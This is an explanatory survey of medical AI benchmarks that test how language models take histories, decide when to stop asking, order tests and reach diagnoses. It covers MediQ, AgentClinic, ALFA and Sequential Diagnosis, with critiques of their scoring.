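In one failed MedRoundsQA consultation, the patient is a 63-year-old man who is tired and confused. His chart note shows severely low blood sodium, which points towards the correct diagnosis, a hormonal disorder that makes the body retain water. The doctor model had the sodium result from the start but spent 20 turns on his symptoms and habits without ever naming a disease.

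To test whether models have trouble combining facts scattered over many turns, researchers have to hold the facts constant and change only their presentation. CRAFT-MD does this by comparing a conversation with its summary, and the better results with summaries suggest that models do have some trouble. MedRoundsQA and Hx2Dx have no such comparison.

MedRoundsQA includes a manual review of 943 consultations that GPT-4o, DeepSeek-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Flash got wrong. In 40% of them, the model hedged or gave general advice about further tests even after it had enough evidence. In 30%, it never asked the decisive questions. Poor use of evidence therefore looks like a bigger problem than failure to gather it, but the grading rules inflate the 40% figure. An answer such as "appendicitis vs. gastroenteritis" counts as wrong even if one of the two is correct, though a real doctor might reasonably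 stop there and order a test.

A model that reasons badly from any set of facts will also do badly on the written case, so subtracting its conversation accuracy from its written-case accuracy removes those errors. Kesmen and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 was weak both at gathering information and at reasoning from it on CLIMB. They compared its questions with those of a decision tree, a simple program that always asks the question that most reduces uncertainty. When the same statistical program made the diagnosis from each set of answers, it did worse with the ones GPT-5.6 had collected, although GPT-5.6 had asked more questions. GPT-5.6 also fell short when it received the tree's evidence, or even the full record. Its fall in accuracy from the written case to the conversation mostly reflects its weakness in gathering information.

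In KlinikeBench, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's diagnostic accuracy fell from 63.9% on a written intake summary to 29.4% in conversation. Neglected history questions can hardly explain the fall, because the model raised 87.8% of the must-ask topics, about as many as GPT-6 Astra, which got 87.4% of the diagnoses right. DeepSeek-V4-Pro may have had trouble managing the dialogue or the software tools. On the same cases, GPT-5.4 did 12.9 points better in conversation than on the written summary. The summary contained no test results, so the conversation may have given GPT-5.4 more information. A fall in accuracy is only meaningful if the written case contains everything that the conversation could reveal.

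### Answer options and turn limits

The effect of answer options is the easiest to isolate, because researchers can remove them from a vignette and change nothing else. CRAFT-MD and the neurosurgery study both did this, and in MedRoundsQA removing the options lowered models' accuracy by 10 to 26 points. If a study compares multiple-choice accuracy with accuracy in a conversation without options, the measured drop includes this loss. MedRoundsQA and Hx2Dx avoid this by leaving options out of both the vignette and the conversation.

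Rerunning the conversations with a different turn limit shows whether the limit affects accuracy. Mohamed and colleagues found that accuracy improved little after 6 to 12 turns, even though the questions became more relevant. *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024), an older study of Google's AMIE system, cut finished transcripts short instead and found that AMIE's accuracy levelled off within 10 turns, whether AMIE or human doctors had asked the questions. A plateau means that the model gains little from continuing in the same way, but it may still be missing facts.

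Fang and colleagues raised or removed KlinikeBench's 32-step limit for five models on 50 cases. Diagnostic accuracy changed by at most 8 points and did not always rise, but the models were still limited to ten turns with the patient. The extra steps helped more with the tasks' other requirements. With 45 steps, Grok 4.7 passed 50% of the tasks instead of 22%, with no change in its diagnoses. AgentClinic's developers also varied their limit, but Ravenda and colleagues did not. GPT-6 Luna used nearly all of the 50 turns they allowed, so the limit may explain some of its fall in accuracy.

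### Splitting one fall into its parts

No single study has made all of these comparisons on the same cases. Suppose one did, using 100 cases and one doctor model and changing one thing at a time. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Version of the test | Correct | Points lost | Cause of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vignette with answer options | 90 | | |
| Vignette without options | 75 | 15 | Loss of answer options |
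| Transcript in which someone has already asked for every fact | 67 | 8 | Poorer use of scattered facts |
| Model's own conversation, checked simulator, no turn limit | 49 | 18 | Facts never asked for |
| The same with an ordinary simulator | 45 | 4 | Facts withheld |
| The same with a limit of 10 turns | 42 | 3 | Turn limit |

The total fall is 90 − 42 = 48 points, but missing questions account for only 18 of them. A study that started from the vignette without options would report a fall of 33 points for the same model. The simulator and the turn limit together cost 7 points, which say more about the test than about the model. (MediQ also measures how well a model does with only the opening information or none at all, which gives these scores a floor.)

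How the drop is divided among the causes also depends on the order of the steps, because the causes affect one another. Answer options indicate which diseases to ask about, so removing them can lower accuracy more in a conversation than on paper. Sangwon and colleagues found that removing the options lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 11 points with the vignette and 31 in conversation with the patient alone, but only 6 when the model could also request findings and tests. If the invented study had removed the options last, the drop attributed to them could have been much larger or smaller than 15 points.

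## Deciding whether to ask or to answer: MediQ

A model that questions a patient has to decide after every reply whether it has enough information to answer. *MediQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that tests this decision. Language models tend to answer whatever they are asked. When *MediQ* gave them incomplete cases without mentioning that they could ask questions, they always answered immediately.

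### The task and the cases

MediQ treats the patient record as a set of facts, K. The doctor model starts with k₀, which contains the patient's age, sex and main complaint. It also sees a multiple-choice question about the case. Some subset of the record, K*, is enough to answer that question. The model's knowledge grows with each reply:

K₀ = {k₀}, and Kₜ = Kₜ₋₁ ∪ {the facts in reply t}.

An ideal doctor model would stop asking questions as soon as Kₜ contains all of K*. MediQ measures accuracy and the number of questions rather than checking this directly, because it is hard to say which questions were the right ones.

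MediQ builds its cases from existing vignettes. It separates the age, sex and complaint from each vignette and gives the remaining text to the patient simulator. MedQA became iMedQA, with 1,273 test cases, and CRAFT-MD's skin cases became iCraft-MD, with 140.

Li, Balachandran and colleagues show one conversion in their slides on MediQ. A 27-year-old woman, nine weeks into her first pregnancy, comes for a prenatal visit. The doctor model has to choose the most likely cause of her anaemia from vitamin B12 deficiency, gestational anaemia, iron deficiency and thalassaemia trait (an inherited, usually mild blood condition). The simulator holds the rest of the record, including her vegetarian diet, her move from Nepal seven years ago and her blood results.

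### Three designs for the simulated patient

MediQ compares three ways of making GPT-3.5 play the patient. Direct gives it the record and the doctor model's question and tells it to answer. Instruct also tells it to use only the record, infer nothing, and say so if the record has no answer. Fact-Select breaks the record into single facts, and GPT-3.5 replies with at most two that answer the question. If none fits, it replies that the patient cannot answer and tells the doctor model not to ask again.

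MediQ scores factuality by splitting each reply into single statements and calculating the share that the record supports. Relevance is the similarity in meaning between a reply and the fact its question was written to elicit. Human annotators also compared pairs of replies from different designs, and the table includes the share of comparisons each design won.

| Design | Factuality | Comparisons won | Relevance |
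|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 55.9 | 36% | 75.5 |
| Instruct | 62.8 | 37% | 78.6 |
| Fact-Select | 89.1 | 64% | 79.9 |

Some of the errors behind the low scores are serious. In one, Direct generated a claim that the patient had started insulin the week before, although the record listed no medicines. But harmless replies can also lower the factuality score. Direct's reply was sometimes just "yes", which can be true without matching any statement in the record. Fact-Select has an advantage on this score because it copies its statements from the record. The annotators' preference for Fact-Select is partly biased in the same way, because the team had asked them to mark down bare yes-or-no replies. All the later experiments use Fact-Select.

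### Five modules and several ways to abstain

On the doctor's side, MediQ divides each turn into modules:

1. Initial assessment: the doctor model reads the opening facts and the question, and considers what information a doctor would need. It doesn't choose an option yet.
2. Abstention: it judges whether it is confident enough to answer.
3. Question generation: if it isn't, it writes one narrow question that it has not asked before.
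4. Information integration: ordinary software adds the question and the reply to the conversation log, and the doctor model returns to the abstention step.
5. Decision making: once it is confident enough, it picks an option.

The simplest version, Basic, merges the second and third modules. A single instruction tells the model to give the letter of an option if it is confident, and otherwise to ask a question. The other versions ask about confidence separately, in one of three formats:

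- Numerical: the model gives a probability between 0 and 1 that it can pick the correct option, and it answers if this passes a threshold.
- Binary: the model says yes or no.
- Scale: the model chooses one of five ratings, from "very unconfident" to "very confident", each with a written definition. "Somewhat unconfident", for example, means that the evidence supports more than one option. A threshold again decides whether it answers.

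The team also tried two additions. With rationale generation, the model writes a one-sentence reason before it states its confidence. With self-consistency, it makes the judgement several times and the software combines the results. The three formats performed about equally well without either addition. Rationales improved all three, but self-consistency lowered accuracy unless the model also wrote rationales. The best combination was the five-point scale with rationales and three repetitions.

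### Results

The models in the main experiment are all from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are out of date, but the comparisons between columns are still useful. "Best" is the combination just described, and all figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Cases and model | Full record | Opening facts only | No patient facts | Basic | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iMedQA: Llama 3 8B | 68.1 | 52.0 | 40.4 | 33.0 | 45.8 |
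| iMedQA: Llama 3 70B | 84.7 | 58.5 | 46.3 | 55.1 | 60.9 |
| iMedQA: GPT-3.5 | 55.8 | 45.6 | 36.7 | 42.2 | 50.2 |
| iMedQA: GPT-4 | 79.7 | 54.5 | 42.2 | 55.4 | 66.1 |
| iCraft-MD: Llama 3 8B | 76.4 | 51.4 | 29.3 | 42.9 | 50.0 |
| iCraft-MD: Llama 3 70B | 82.1 | 60.7 | 52.9 | 62.1 | 72.1 |
| iCraft-MD: GPT-3.5 | 82.1 | 53.6 | 29.3 | 45.0 | 59.3 |
| iCraft-MD: GPT-4 | 91.4 | 67.9 | 43.6 | 73.6 | 84.3 |

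The first three columns involve no conversation. Hiding most of the record lowered GPT-4's score on iMedQA by about 25 points, and asking questions recovered 12 of them at best. In five of the eight rows, Basic did worse than answering immediately from the same opening facts. A separate abstention step improved on Basic in every row, but Llama 3 8B still did better when it asked nothing.

MediQ's headline percentages are relative changes rather than percentage points, and they don't quite match the table below. The last three rows are for GPT-3.5 on iMedQA, which the team used for its detailed analysis.

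| Comparison | Stated in the text | Calculated from the table |
|---|---|---|
| Basic against opening facts only, all models | −11.3% | −8.8% |
| Best against Basic | +22.3% | +19.0% |
| Best against opening facts only | +12.1% | +10.1% |
| Share of the gap between opening facts and full record that Best closes | 51.2% | 45.1% |

The GPT-3.5 figures in the text all imply a best score of about 51%, but the table gives 50.2%, so the text figures may come from a slightly different run. The difference is within the margin of error. The 22.3% improvement is a gain of about 8 percentage points.

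The mismatch in the first row matters more, because that figure supports the claim that an option to ask questions makes models worse. The −8.8% is a plain average of the eight relative changes. (Averaging the iMedQA rows alone gives −12.0%, which is closer to the stated figure.) Llama 3 8B accounts for most of the fall, and without it the average is −2.8%. GPT-4, the strongest model in the experiment, improved slightly on both sets of cases. The claim therefore holds for the weaker models but was already doubtful for GPT-4.

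### Why the option to ask lowered accuracy

The team examined GPT-3.5's iMedQA conversations to find out why its accuracy fell from 45.6% to 42.2%. Many of the model's questions had no answer in the record, and it often repeated them despite being told not to. When the researchers removed the unanswerable questions from the finished conversations and had the model choose an option again, it recovered about 2 percentage points. Removing the repeated questions instead also recovered about 2, and removing both kinds did no better, probably because they were largely the same questions.

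Next they rewrote the conversations as prose. They dropped the doctor's questions, kept the patient's replies as a paragraph, and turned each unanswerable question into a statement that the information was unavailable. With the repeats removed as well, accuracy was 5.7 points higher than in Basic and 2.3 points higher than with the opening facts alone. GPT-3.5's questions had brought out useful facts, but the cluttered dialogue lowered its accuracy more than those facts raised it. Because the rewriting added no medical information, this is good evidence for the difficulty with scattered facts described in the previous section.

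Clutter explains Llama 3 8B's result less well. On iMedQA it scored 33.0% in Basic, lower than its 40.4% with no patient facts at all. In most cases, none of the models asked any questions, so the conversation had no clutter. The instruction to choose between asking and answering may itself have confused the smaller model.

### One case at two confidence thresholds

Researchers can adjust when a model asks a question rather than answers by changing its confidence threshold. MediQ tested thresholds from 60% to 90%. The table shows the pregnant woman's case at 60% and 90%. The facts come from her record, but the questions and confidence levels are invented.

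| Latest question and reply | Leading option and confidence | Threshold of 60% | Threshold of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: opening facts only | Iron deficiency, 50% | Ask | Ask |
| Diet? Vegetarian | Iron deficiency, 65% | Answer iron deficiency | Ask |
| Average red cell size? 65 μm³, very small | Iron deficiency, 70% | | Ask |
| Red cell count? 5.5 million per mm³ | Thalassaemia trait, 80% | | Ask |
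| Variation in red cell size? 13.5%, normal | Thalassaemia trait, 92% | | Answer thalassaemia trait |

Iron deficiency is a reasonable first guess in a pregnant vegetarian. Iron deficiency and thalassaemia trait both shrink the red cells, but iron deficiency usually lowers their number and makes their sizes uneven. Her red cell count is high and the variation in size is normal, so thalassaemia trait is the better answer. The model with the stricter threshold reaches it after three more questions. A strict threshold only helps if the model asks relevant questions. Three questions about sleep and exercise could have made it more confident in the wrong answer.

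Across iMedQA, GPT-3.5's accuracy generally rose with the threshold, then levelled off as later questions became irrelevant or repetitive. Asking every patient the same fixed number of questions worked worse, and accuracy fell when that number was too high. According to the slides, the best system used a 90% threshold, but GPT-3.5's best score was about 50%, so a 90% threshold doesn't produce 90% accuracy.

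Rationales made the model more cautious and brought its stated confidence somewhat closer to its accuracy. Their main benefit seems to have been better questions. In one example, the doctor model's rationale was that the patient had listed her medicines but had not mentioned any history of liver disease. The question module received this rationale and asked about yellow skin, abdominal pain and dark urine. When the researchers hid the abstention module's output from the question module, accuracy fell.

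MediQ reports accuracy and the number of questions side by side but doesn't specify how large a gain in accuracy justifies an extra question. Suppose that a higher threshold raises accuracy from 50% to 56% and the average number of questions from one to four. Accuracy then rises by an average of two percentage points per extra question. That gain easily justifies a question about diet but may not justify one that requires a scan to answer, and MediQ counts both as one question.

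### What a MediQ score leaves out

The answer options stay visible throughout, so the model can use them to choose what to ask. The question can also reveal facts about the patient. For example, the pregnant woman's opening information doesn't mention anaemia, but the question is about its cause. Without any patient facts, models scored between 29% and 53%, compared with about 25% for random guessing.

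This problem grows as models improve. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* that a 30-billion-parameter model gets roughly 60–70% of MediQ's cases right from the opening information alone. The model didn't need to ask questions in those cases, so a high final score is weak evidence that it can ask good ones.

The simulator is also easier to question than a real patient. Fact-Select answers with third-person statements from the record and never forgets or misunderstands. It gives laboratory values on request, as the pregnant woman does in the example, so the doctor model doesn't have to order a test or wait for the result.

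Sometimes, though, the record doesn't contain the answer to a good question. A docter who suspected thalassaemia in this woman would probably ask whether it runs in her family. Her record doesn't mention this, so the simulator would reply that she cannot answer. The question would earn no credit, and the useless exchange would stay in the log. Because exam vignettes are short, models that take a thorough history are probably penalized most.

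### Training models to ask better questions: ALFA

A threshold controls when a model asks but does little to improve its questions. In *Aligning LLMs to Ask Good Questions*, Li, Mun and colleagues (2025) trained models to ask better ones with a method called ALFA. They started from six qualities of a good clinical question: it should be clear, focused on one gap in the information, answerable by this patient, medically accurate and relevant to the diagnosis, and it should not steer the patient towards a particular disease.

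The training material came from r/AskDocs, a forum where people describe their health problems and others ask follow-up questions. A large language model rewrote a sample of these questions to be better or worse in one quality at a time. A model grader then discarded the pairs that lacked the intended difference, which left about 80,000. The researchers trained small Llama models to prefer the better question in each pair. In the main version, they trained a separate model for each of six qualities and then merged the models.

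For the test, they put the trained models into MediQ's question module and left the other modules unchanged. The cases were 302 multiple-choice questions based on forum posts, which OpenAI's o1 model wrote and two medical experts annotated. These were the accuracies, in percent:

| Training | 3B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 73.5 | 72.5 |
| Imitating the forum's questions | 79.0 | 85.1 |
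| Pairs marked only as better or worse overall | 83.8 | 85.8 |
| ALFA with six qualities | 87.8 | 88.1 |

Li, Mun and colleagues report a 56.6% reduction in diagnostic errors, which is again a relative figure. The 8B model's error rate fell from 27.5% to 11.9%. Imitating human questions produced most of that gain, cutting the error rate to 14.9% on its own. The remaining 3 points amount to nine patients. Using six separate qualities instead of a general "better or worse" had a similarly small advantage, of twelve patients for the 3B model and seven for the 8B model. ALFA clearly beats no training, but 302 cases provide only modest evidence for its particular training method.

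The experiment also includes a case where better questions did not lead to higher diagnostic accuracy. A model grader preferred one ALFA version's questions to the untrained model's 98% of the time, and medical experts also strongly preferred them. Yet this version's diagnostic accuracy was 84.4%, lower than the 86.8% of a version whose questions were preferred only 65% of the time. The researchers point out that the records contain only what people on the forum had asked about. The simulator therefore can't answer a better question if nobody on the forum asked it.

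The researchers also describe a ceiling of 86.75%, the diagnosis module's accuracy when it had the complete information. Better questions should not raise accuracy much further. Some ALFA models exceeded this figure, which the researchers take as a sign that the questions themselves guide the reasoning. The 8B model in the table exceeded it by four patients, which could easily be chance.

### Newer models and the decision to stop

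Accuracy is a poor guide to whether a model asked enough, so Huang and colleagues built problems in which the necessary facts are known, as if K* were labelled in every MediQ record. They took their medical problems from decision trees in clinical guidelines and textbooks. They hide the last few findings on the path to a diagnosis or treatment, and the model requests findings one at a time. The main score, final sufficiency, measures whether the information the model ends up with leaves only one possible answer, regardless of the answer it gives. Each opening appears in several problems with different correct answers, so always guessing the most likely answer doesn't work.

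The researchers tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and several open models on these problems and on others from mathematics, logic, biology and general knowledge. The models usually recognized that something was missing but underestimated how much, and they often stopped asking too early. In logic problems with two missing facts, they underestimated the number about four times as often as they overestimated it. Telling them the correct number helped them only a little to choose the right facts. In the guideline problems, models that requested findings in the wrong order were less accurate, even if they eventually obtained all of them. None of these models is among the strongest of late 2026.

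In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) tested more recent models and found large differences between them. They took 50 DDXPlus patients and showed each model 25%, 50%, 75% and then all of the evidence, without saying how much was missing. The model could diagnose, ask for one more fact or hand the case to a clinician. MediQ doesn't allow handing the case over, because the doctor model eventually has to pick an option.

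GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Qwen 3.8 27B disagreed on the action in 137 of the 200 situations. Gemini gave a diagnosis in 92% of cases once it had three quarters of the evidence. Qwen still chose to ask a question in half of the cases when it had all the evidence, compared with 6% for Gemini and 2% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Qwen's choice was not clearly wrong, because it had not been told that the record was complete, and a real patient with such a short history would have more to tell.

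Whether Qwen's questions helped is less clear. In 105 situations where it asked and a fact was available, Yang and Wu compared the fact it chose with one picked at random from the same record. Qwen went on to give a diagnosis 68% of the time with its own choice and 57% with the random one, a difference the researchers call inconclusive. Its choices did not reliably lead to more correct diagnoses. The comparison may understate the value of Qwen's questions, because the random fact was the same as Qwen's in 24 of the pairs and Qwen could ask only once.

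The researchers also gave Qwen the same evidence with only two choices, to diagnose or to abstain. When Qwen could ask or hand over, it made fewer wrong diagnoses than in this version, but also fewer correct ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a wrong diagnosis is than an unnecessary referral, which differs greatly between a cold and a collapsed lung.

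## Ordering tests and reaching a diagnosis in steps: AgentClinic

In MediQ, the pregnant woman supplies her own red cell count when the doctor model asks for it. AgentClinic, which Schmidgall and colleagues released in 2024 and revised in 2025, requires the doctor model to order each examination or test by name. A separate program, rather than the patient, returns the result.

### Four agents and one case file

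The simulation uses four language models with different roles, which the developers call agents:

- The doctor agent is the model under test. It starts with a one-sentence task, such as evaluating a patient with chest pain and shortness of breath. It can question the patient, order a test or announce a diagnosis.
- The patient agent sees the symptoms, medical history and habits. It answers in one to three sentences and must not name the disease.
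- The measurement agent sees the examination findings and test results, and returns the ones the doctor agent orders.
- The moderator agent sees the correct diagnosis and the doctor agent's answer. It replies "yes" if they are the same disease and "no" if they aren't.

GPT-4 played the last three roles in the main experiments. Every question and every test order uses up one of 20 interactions.

Each patient has a structured case file, laid out like the instructions for an OSCE station, with separate parts for different agents. GPT-4 filled in the files, and the team checked them by hand. The cases come from three main sources.

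The first is MedQA, which supplied 215 cases. GPT-4 split each vignette, putting the history in the patient's part of the file and the findings in the measurement agent's part.

The second is MIMIC-IV, a research database of anonymized hospital records. Each AgentClinic case must have one correct diagnosis, but only about 6,000 of the 40,000 patients in the database have a single diagnosis. The team took the first 200 of these, so the cases come from real patients who are not typical of the database. These case files are much more detailed than the exam cases. In one example, an order for a blood count returns 13 values.

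The third source is the case challenges in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which come with medical images. AgentClinic uses a sample of 120 of the 932 challenges. The journal gives readers a list of possible answers, but the doctor agent has to name the diagnosis without one.

### One case from complaint to verdict

Schmidgall and colleagues print the file of a 45-year-old man with a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. The replies below come from that file, but the questions and their order are invented.

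| Interaction | Question or order | Who answers | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How did the pain start? | Patient | Suddenly this morning, while walking the dog; a tightness across the chest |
| 2 | Any fever, cough or leg swelling? | Patient | No |
| 3 | Vital signs | Measurement | Heart rate 102, 20 breaths a minute, temperature 36.8°C |
| 4 | Electrocardiogram | Measurement | Normal rhythm, no sign of a heart attack |
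| 5 | Troponin | Measurement | Normal |
| 6 | D-dimer | Measurement | Elevated |
| 7 | CT scan of the lung arteries | Measurement | Acute pulmonary embolism in the right lower lobe |

The man smokes and has high blood pressure, so a heart attack is an obvious first suspicion. The normal electrocardiogram and troponin (a protein that damaged heart muscle releases) make it less likely. D-dimer is a fragment left when the body breaks down a clot, so the high value suggests an embolism, and the scan confirms it. The doctor agent gives its diagnosis with 13 interactions left. The moderator compares it with the file and answers "yes".

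The last reply in the table contains the diagnosis, so the doctor agent doesn't have to interpret a scan. This case mainly tests whether it orders the right one. Current models are unreliable at interpreting scans. *HealthAgentBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave models raw material such as complete CT scans, tissue slides and hospital databases. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, completing 57.3% of the 75 tasks, and GPT-6 Astra completed 50.7%. CT and MRI scans were among the hardest materials. These percentages aren't comparable with AgentClinic's, because many of the tasks require several correct answers at once.

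Another weakness is that the instructions allow the measurement agent to answer "Normal Readings" when a test is missing from the file. This keeps the consultation going, but the answer can be false. Suppose the doctor agent orders a ventilation-perfusion scan, an alternative to CT that compares the flow of air and blood in the lungs. The man's file doesn't include one, so the measurement agent could report a normal result. In a real patient, a normal scan would be strong evidence against an embolism, so the doctor agent would be misled after ordering a reasonable test. Schmidgall and colleagues don't report how often this happens.

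### Results on exam, hospital and image cases

The scores are percentages of correct diagnoses. They are now out of date, because the doctor models in the main experiments are all from 2024 or earlier.

| Doctor model | Exam cases | Hospital cases | Image cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.1 | 42.9 | 37.2 |
| GPT-4 | 51.6 | 34.0 | 27.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 37.1 | 29.5 | not tested |
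| GPT-3.5 | 36.6 | 27.5 | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 34.2 | 24.0 | 21.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 19.0 | 8.5 | not tested |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.5 | 13.5 | not tested |

Every model except Llama 2 did worse on the hospital cases than on the exam cases. One likely reason is that exam writers make sure the facts in a question point to one answer, while the facts in a hospital record may not. The experiment doesn't test this explanation.

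The scores for image cases are from a version in which the doctor agent received the image at the start. When it had to request the image, each model's accuracy fell by about two percentage points, or two to three cases. The drop may have been small either because the models nearly always requested the image or because seeing it helped them very little.

Schmidgall and colleagues also compared these results with the models' scores on the original MedQA questions and found that MedQA scores only weakly predicted performance in AgentClinic. This is plausible, given the falls from written cases to conversations described earlier, but seven models is a small sample for such a claim. GPT-4o was much stronger than GPT-3.5 on exam questions, yet it scored slightly lower here. It may have been poor at consulting, or it may have had trouble with the format, since the doctor agent has to use set phrases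 to order a test or announce a diagnosis.

### How the setup changes the score

The team reran the exam cases with GPT-4 as the doctor and different limits on the number of interactions:

| Limit | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 25% | 38% | 52% | 48% | 43% |

Halving the limit from 20 to 10 halved the accuracy, partly because GPT-4 never gave a diagnosis in some consultations. KlinikeBench reduces this problem with a final prompt for a diagnosis. Accuracy also fell from 52% to 48% when the limit was raised above 20. The team suggests that GPT-4 had trouble with the longer conversations, but with 215 cases the margin of error is about 7 points either way, so this drop could easily be chance.

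The choice of patient model made a smaller difference. GPT-4's accuracy as the doctor was 52% with GPT-4 as the patient, 48% with GPT-3.5 and 46% with Mixtral, and these differences are within the margin of error. In the dialogues, GPT-3.5 tended to repeat the question in its answer, while GPT-4 more often added something useful, which may explain why accuracy was higher with GPT-4. For example, when asked about recent infections, a GPT-4 patient mentioned two colds and a stomach bug.

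Schmidgall and colleagues also suspect that a doctor model has an advantage when the same model plays the patient. GPT-3.5 scored 37% with itself as the patient and 38% with GPT-4, a smaller gain than they had expected from GPT-4's fuller answers. This is thin evidence, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet got the best score with a GPT-4 patient.

Case selection may matter more. To compare languages, the team used 749 cases adapted from the exam cases, 107 in each of seven languages. In English, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 53.2% on this set and GPT-4 scored 40.2%, both about 10 points lower than in the main experiment. The team doesn't explain why. Scores for GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 changed by less than 3 points.

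Some of the scores in other languages are hard to believe as measures of medical ability. GPT-3.5 got 35.4% in Korean but 1.9% in Persian, and Llama 3 got nothing right in Spanish. The doctor agent had to issue its commands in the same language as the conversation, so some of these failures may reflect trouble with the commands more than trouble with diagnosis.

Instructions to the doctor agent also have a large effect. Telling Llama 3 to reason step by step before its diagnosis raised its accuracy in English from 21.4% to 35.5%, but the same instruction lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 53.2% to 48.1%. Llama 3 reached 41.1% with a notebook in which it could keep general advice from one patient to the next. However, the software gave it the correct diagnosis after each case when it updated its notes, which the other versions of the test don't do.

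This makes AgentClinic scores from different papers hard to compare. If one paper reports 38% and another 52%, the models may differ in ability, or both papers may have tested GPT-4 with different turn limits. That 14-point gap is larger than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lead over GPT-4 in the main experiment. A fair comparison requires the same cases, turn limit, supporting models and instructions. Even then, the ranking holds only for that setup, since Llama 3 with its notebook beat every version of GPT-3.5 in the same experiment.

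### Instructed bias and simulated trust

AgentClinic also includes more than 20 instructions for giving the patient or the doctor a bias. Some describe cognitive biases (errors of reasoning). For example, a patient may be convinced they have cancer after reading about their symptoms online. Others describe implicit biases (attitudes to groups of people), such as a doctor's distrust of patients of a particular race.

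GPT-4's accuracy fell only slightly, from 52% to between 48% and 51% depending on the type of bias. Mixtral's fell from 37% to 29% when the doctor had a cognitive bias and to about 33% on average with implicit biases. GPT-4's small falls may mean that it diagnosed well in spite of the bias, or that there was hardly any bias in the conversations to begin with. GPT-4 sometimes refused to play the part, openly rejecting the instruction in 25 of 215 dialogues in the gender-bias experiments, and the team found no visible bias in the dialogues with implicit biases. Many of the small falls are also within the margin of error.

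A more basic problem is that these experiments show what happens when a model is told to be biased, while a hospital would want to know whether it treats patients differently without that instruction. Researchers could test this by keeping the doctor agent's instructions neutral and changing only the patient's race or sex in the case file. Schmidgall and colleagues warn that GPT-4's results don't mean it is free of these biases.

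After each consultation, the patient agent rated from 1 to 10 its confidence in the doctor's assessment, its likelihood of following the treatment and its willingness to see the doctor again. Patients who had diagnosed themselves with cancer gave confidence ratings 4.7 points lower than unbiased patients. The ratings were lowest overall when the patient's instructions described distrust of a doctor from a low-ranked medical school.

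These results are partly circular, because the patient agent is instructed to distrust the doctor and then reports low trust. When the researchers asked one such agent why it had given a rating of 2, it cited the doctor's medical school. The consultation still has some influence. Another agent, instructed to distrust the doctor because of gender, gave a 6 and mentioned the doctor's thoroughness. "Compliance" here is also a language model's rating rather than a record of whether real patients followed their treatment. The team acknowledges that real patients might respond differently.

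### Clinicians' ratings of the dialogues

Three people with medical degrees rated 20 of the dialogues on a scale where 5 means semi-realistic and 10 means very realistic. Their average ratings were 6.2 for the doctor agent, 6.7 for the patient agent, 6.3 for the measurement agent and 5.8 for the doctor agent's empathy.

In their comments, the raters described the patient agent as too wordy and too inclined to repeat the doctor's questions. The doctor agent sometimes made basic errors or fixed on one idea, and it usually went straight to the symptoms without a friendly opening. The measurement agent sometimes left values out, in one case returning only two for a complete blood count. The raters scored no real consultations for comparison, so it is hard to tell how far 6.7 is from the score a real patient would get.

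### Newer models

Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Medmarks*, included AgentClinic among 30 medical benchmarks. They used 107 cases and allowed up to 20 turns. They changed the instructions more than for any other benchmark, adding reference examinations, advice on avoiding common failures and reminders of how many turns were left. They also used newer models to grade the diagnoses. AgentClinic scores are sensitive to such choices, so any score from this version should be reported separately from the 2024 results.

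*Medmarks* ranks models by win rate, roughly the share of head-to-head comparisons that a model wins across a group of benchmarks. On the open-ended group, which includes AgentClinic, GPT-5.2 came first of twelve models with a win rate of 0.639, and the small model Qwen3 8B came last with 0.363. The group also includes tests of note-writing and medication advice, and AgentClinic has about half the weight of HealthBench because it has fewer cases. A model could therefore have a high win rate and still be mediocre at AgentClinic.

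For AgentClinic alone, a leaderboard for the hospital cases, Wizwand's *Agentic medical interaction on AgentClinic-MIMIC OOD*, lists these scores from July 2025:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| o3 | 50.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.4% |
| MedGemma 27B | 46.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 43.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 35.2% |

In mid-2025, the best of these models was wrong about half the time, so models still had plenty of room to improve on the test. The test separated the weakest model from the rest. It did not separate the top four, whose scores were within 7 points, about the margin of error for a single score on 200 cases. MedGemma, a medical version of Gemma 3, scored 11 points higher than the general model, so medical training may have helped.

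Much stronger models have come out since. The best recent guide to how well they order tests is KlinikeBench, where the strongest models got about nine in ten diagnoses right. Its cases are different, but scores that high suggest that the AgentClinic figures above greatly understate what current models can do. If newer models also score around 90% on AgentClinic's 107 exam cases, there will be too few cases to rank them reliably.

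### Putting a price on each test: the Sequential Diagnosis benchmark

Like MediQ, AgentClinic counts a simple question and a scan equally. If, to use invented prices, the electrocardiogram and each blood test cost $100 and the CT scan cost $1,000, the tests in the table above would cost $1,300. A doctor model that also ordered a heart MRI and an endoscopy at $1,500 each would bring the total to $4,300, but AgentClinic would give both models full marks for reaching the same diagnosis.

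*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), from a Microsoft team, introduced a benchmark that also measures the cost of reaching each diagnosis. It uses 304 cases from the clinicopathological conferences of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, in which doctors work through a difficult case before learning the answer. At each step, the doctor model or human physician asks a question, orders a test or commits to a final diagnosis. A language model called the Gatekeeper has the full case record and reveals information on request, combining the roles of AgentClinic's patient and measurement agents.

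The team also built the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), a system that guides an existing language model through the diagnosis. Physicians helped design it. The table compares it with o3, a 2025 OpenAI model, working alone. The last column shows average cost divided by accuracy.

| System | Accuracy | Cost per case | Cost per correct diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 | about $9,990 |
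| MAI-DxO, cheaper setting | 79.9% | $2,397 | $3,000 |
| MAI-DxO, more accurate setting | 85.5% | $7,184 | about $8,400 |

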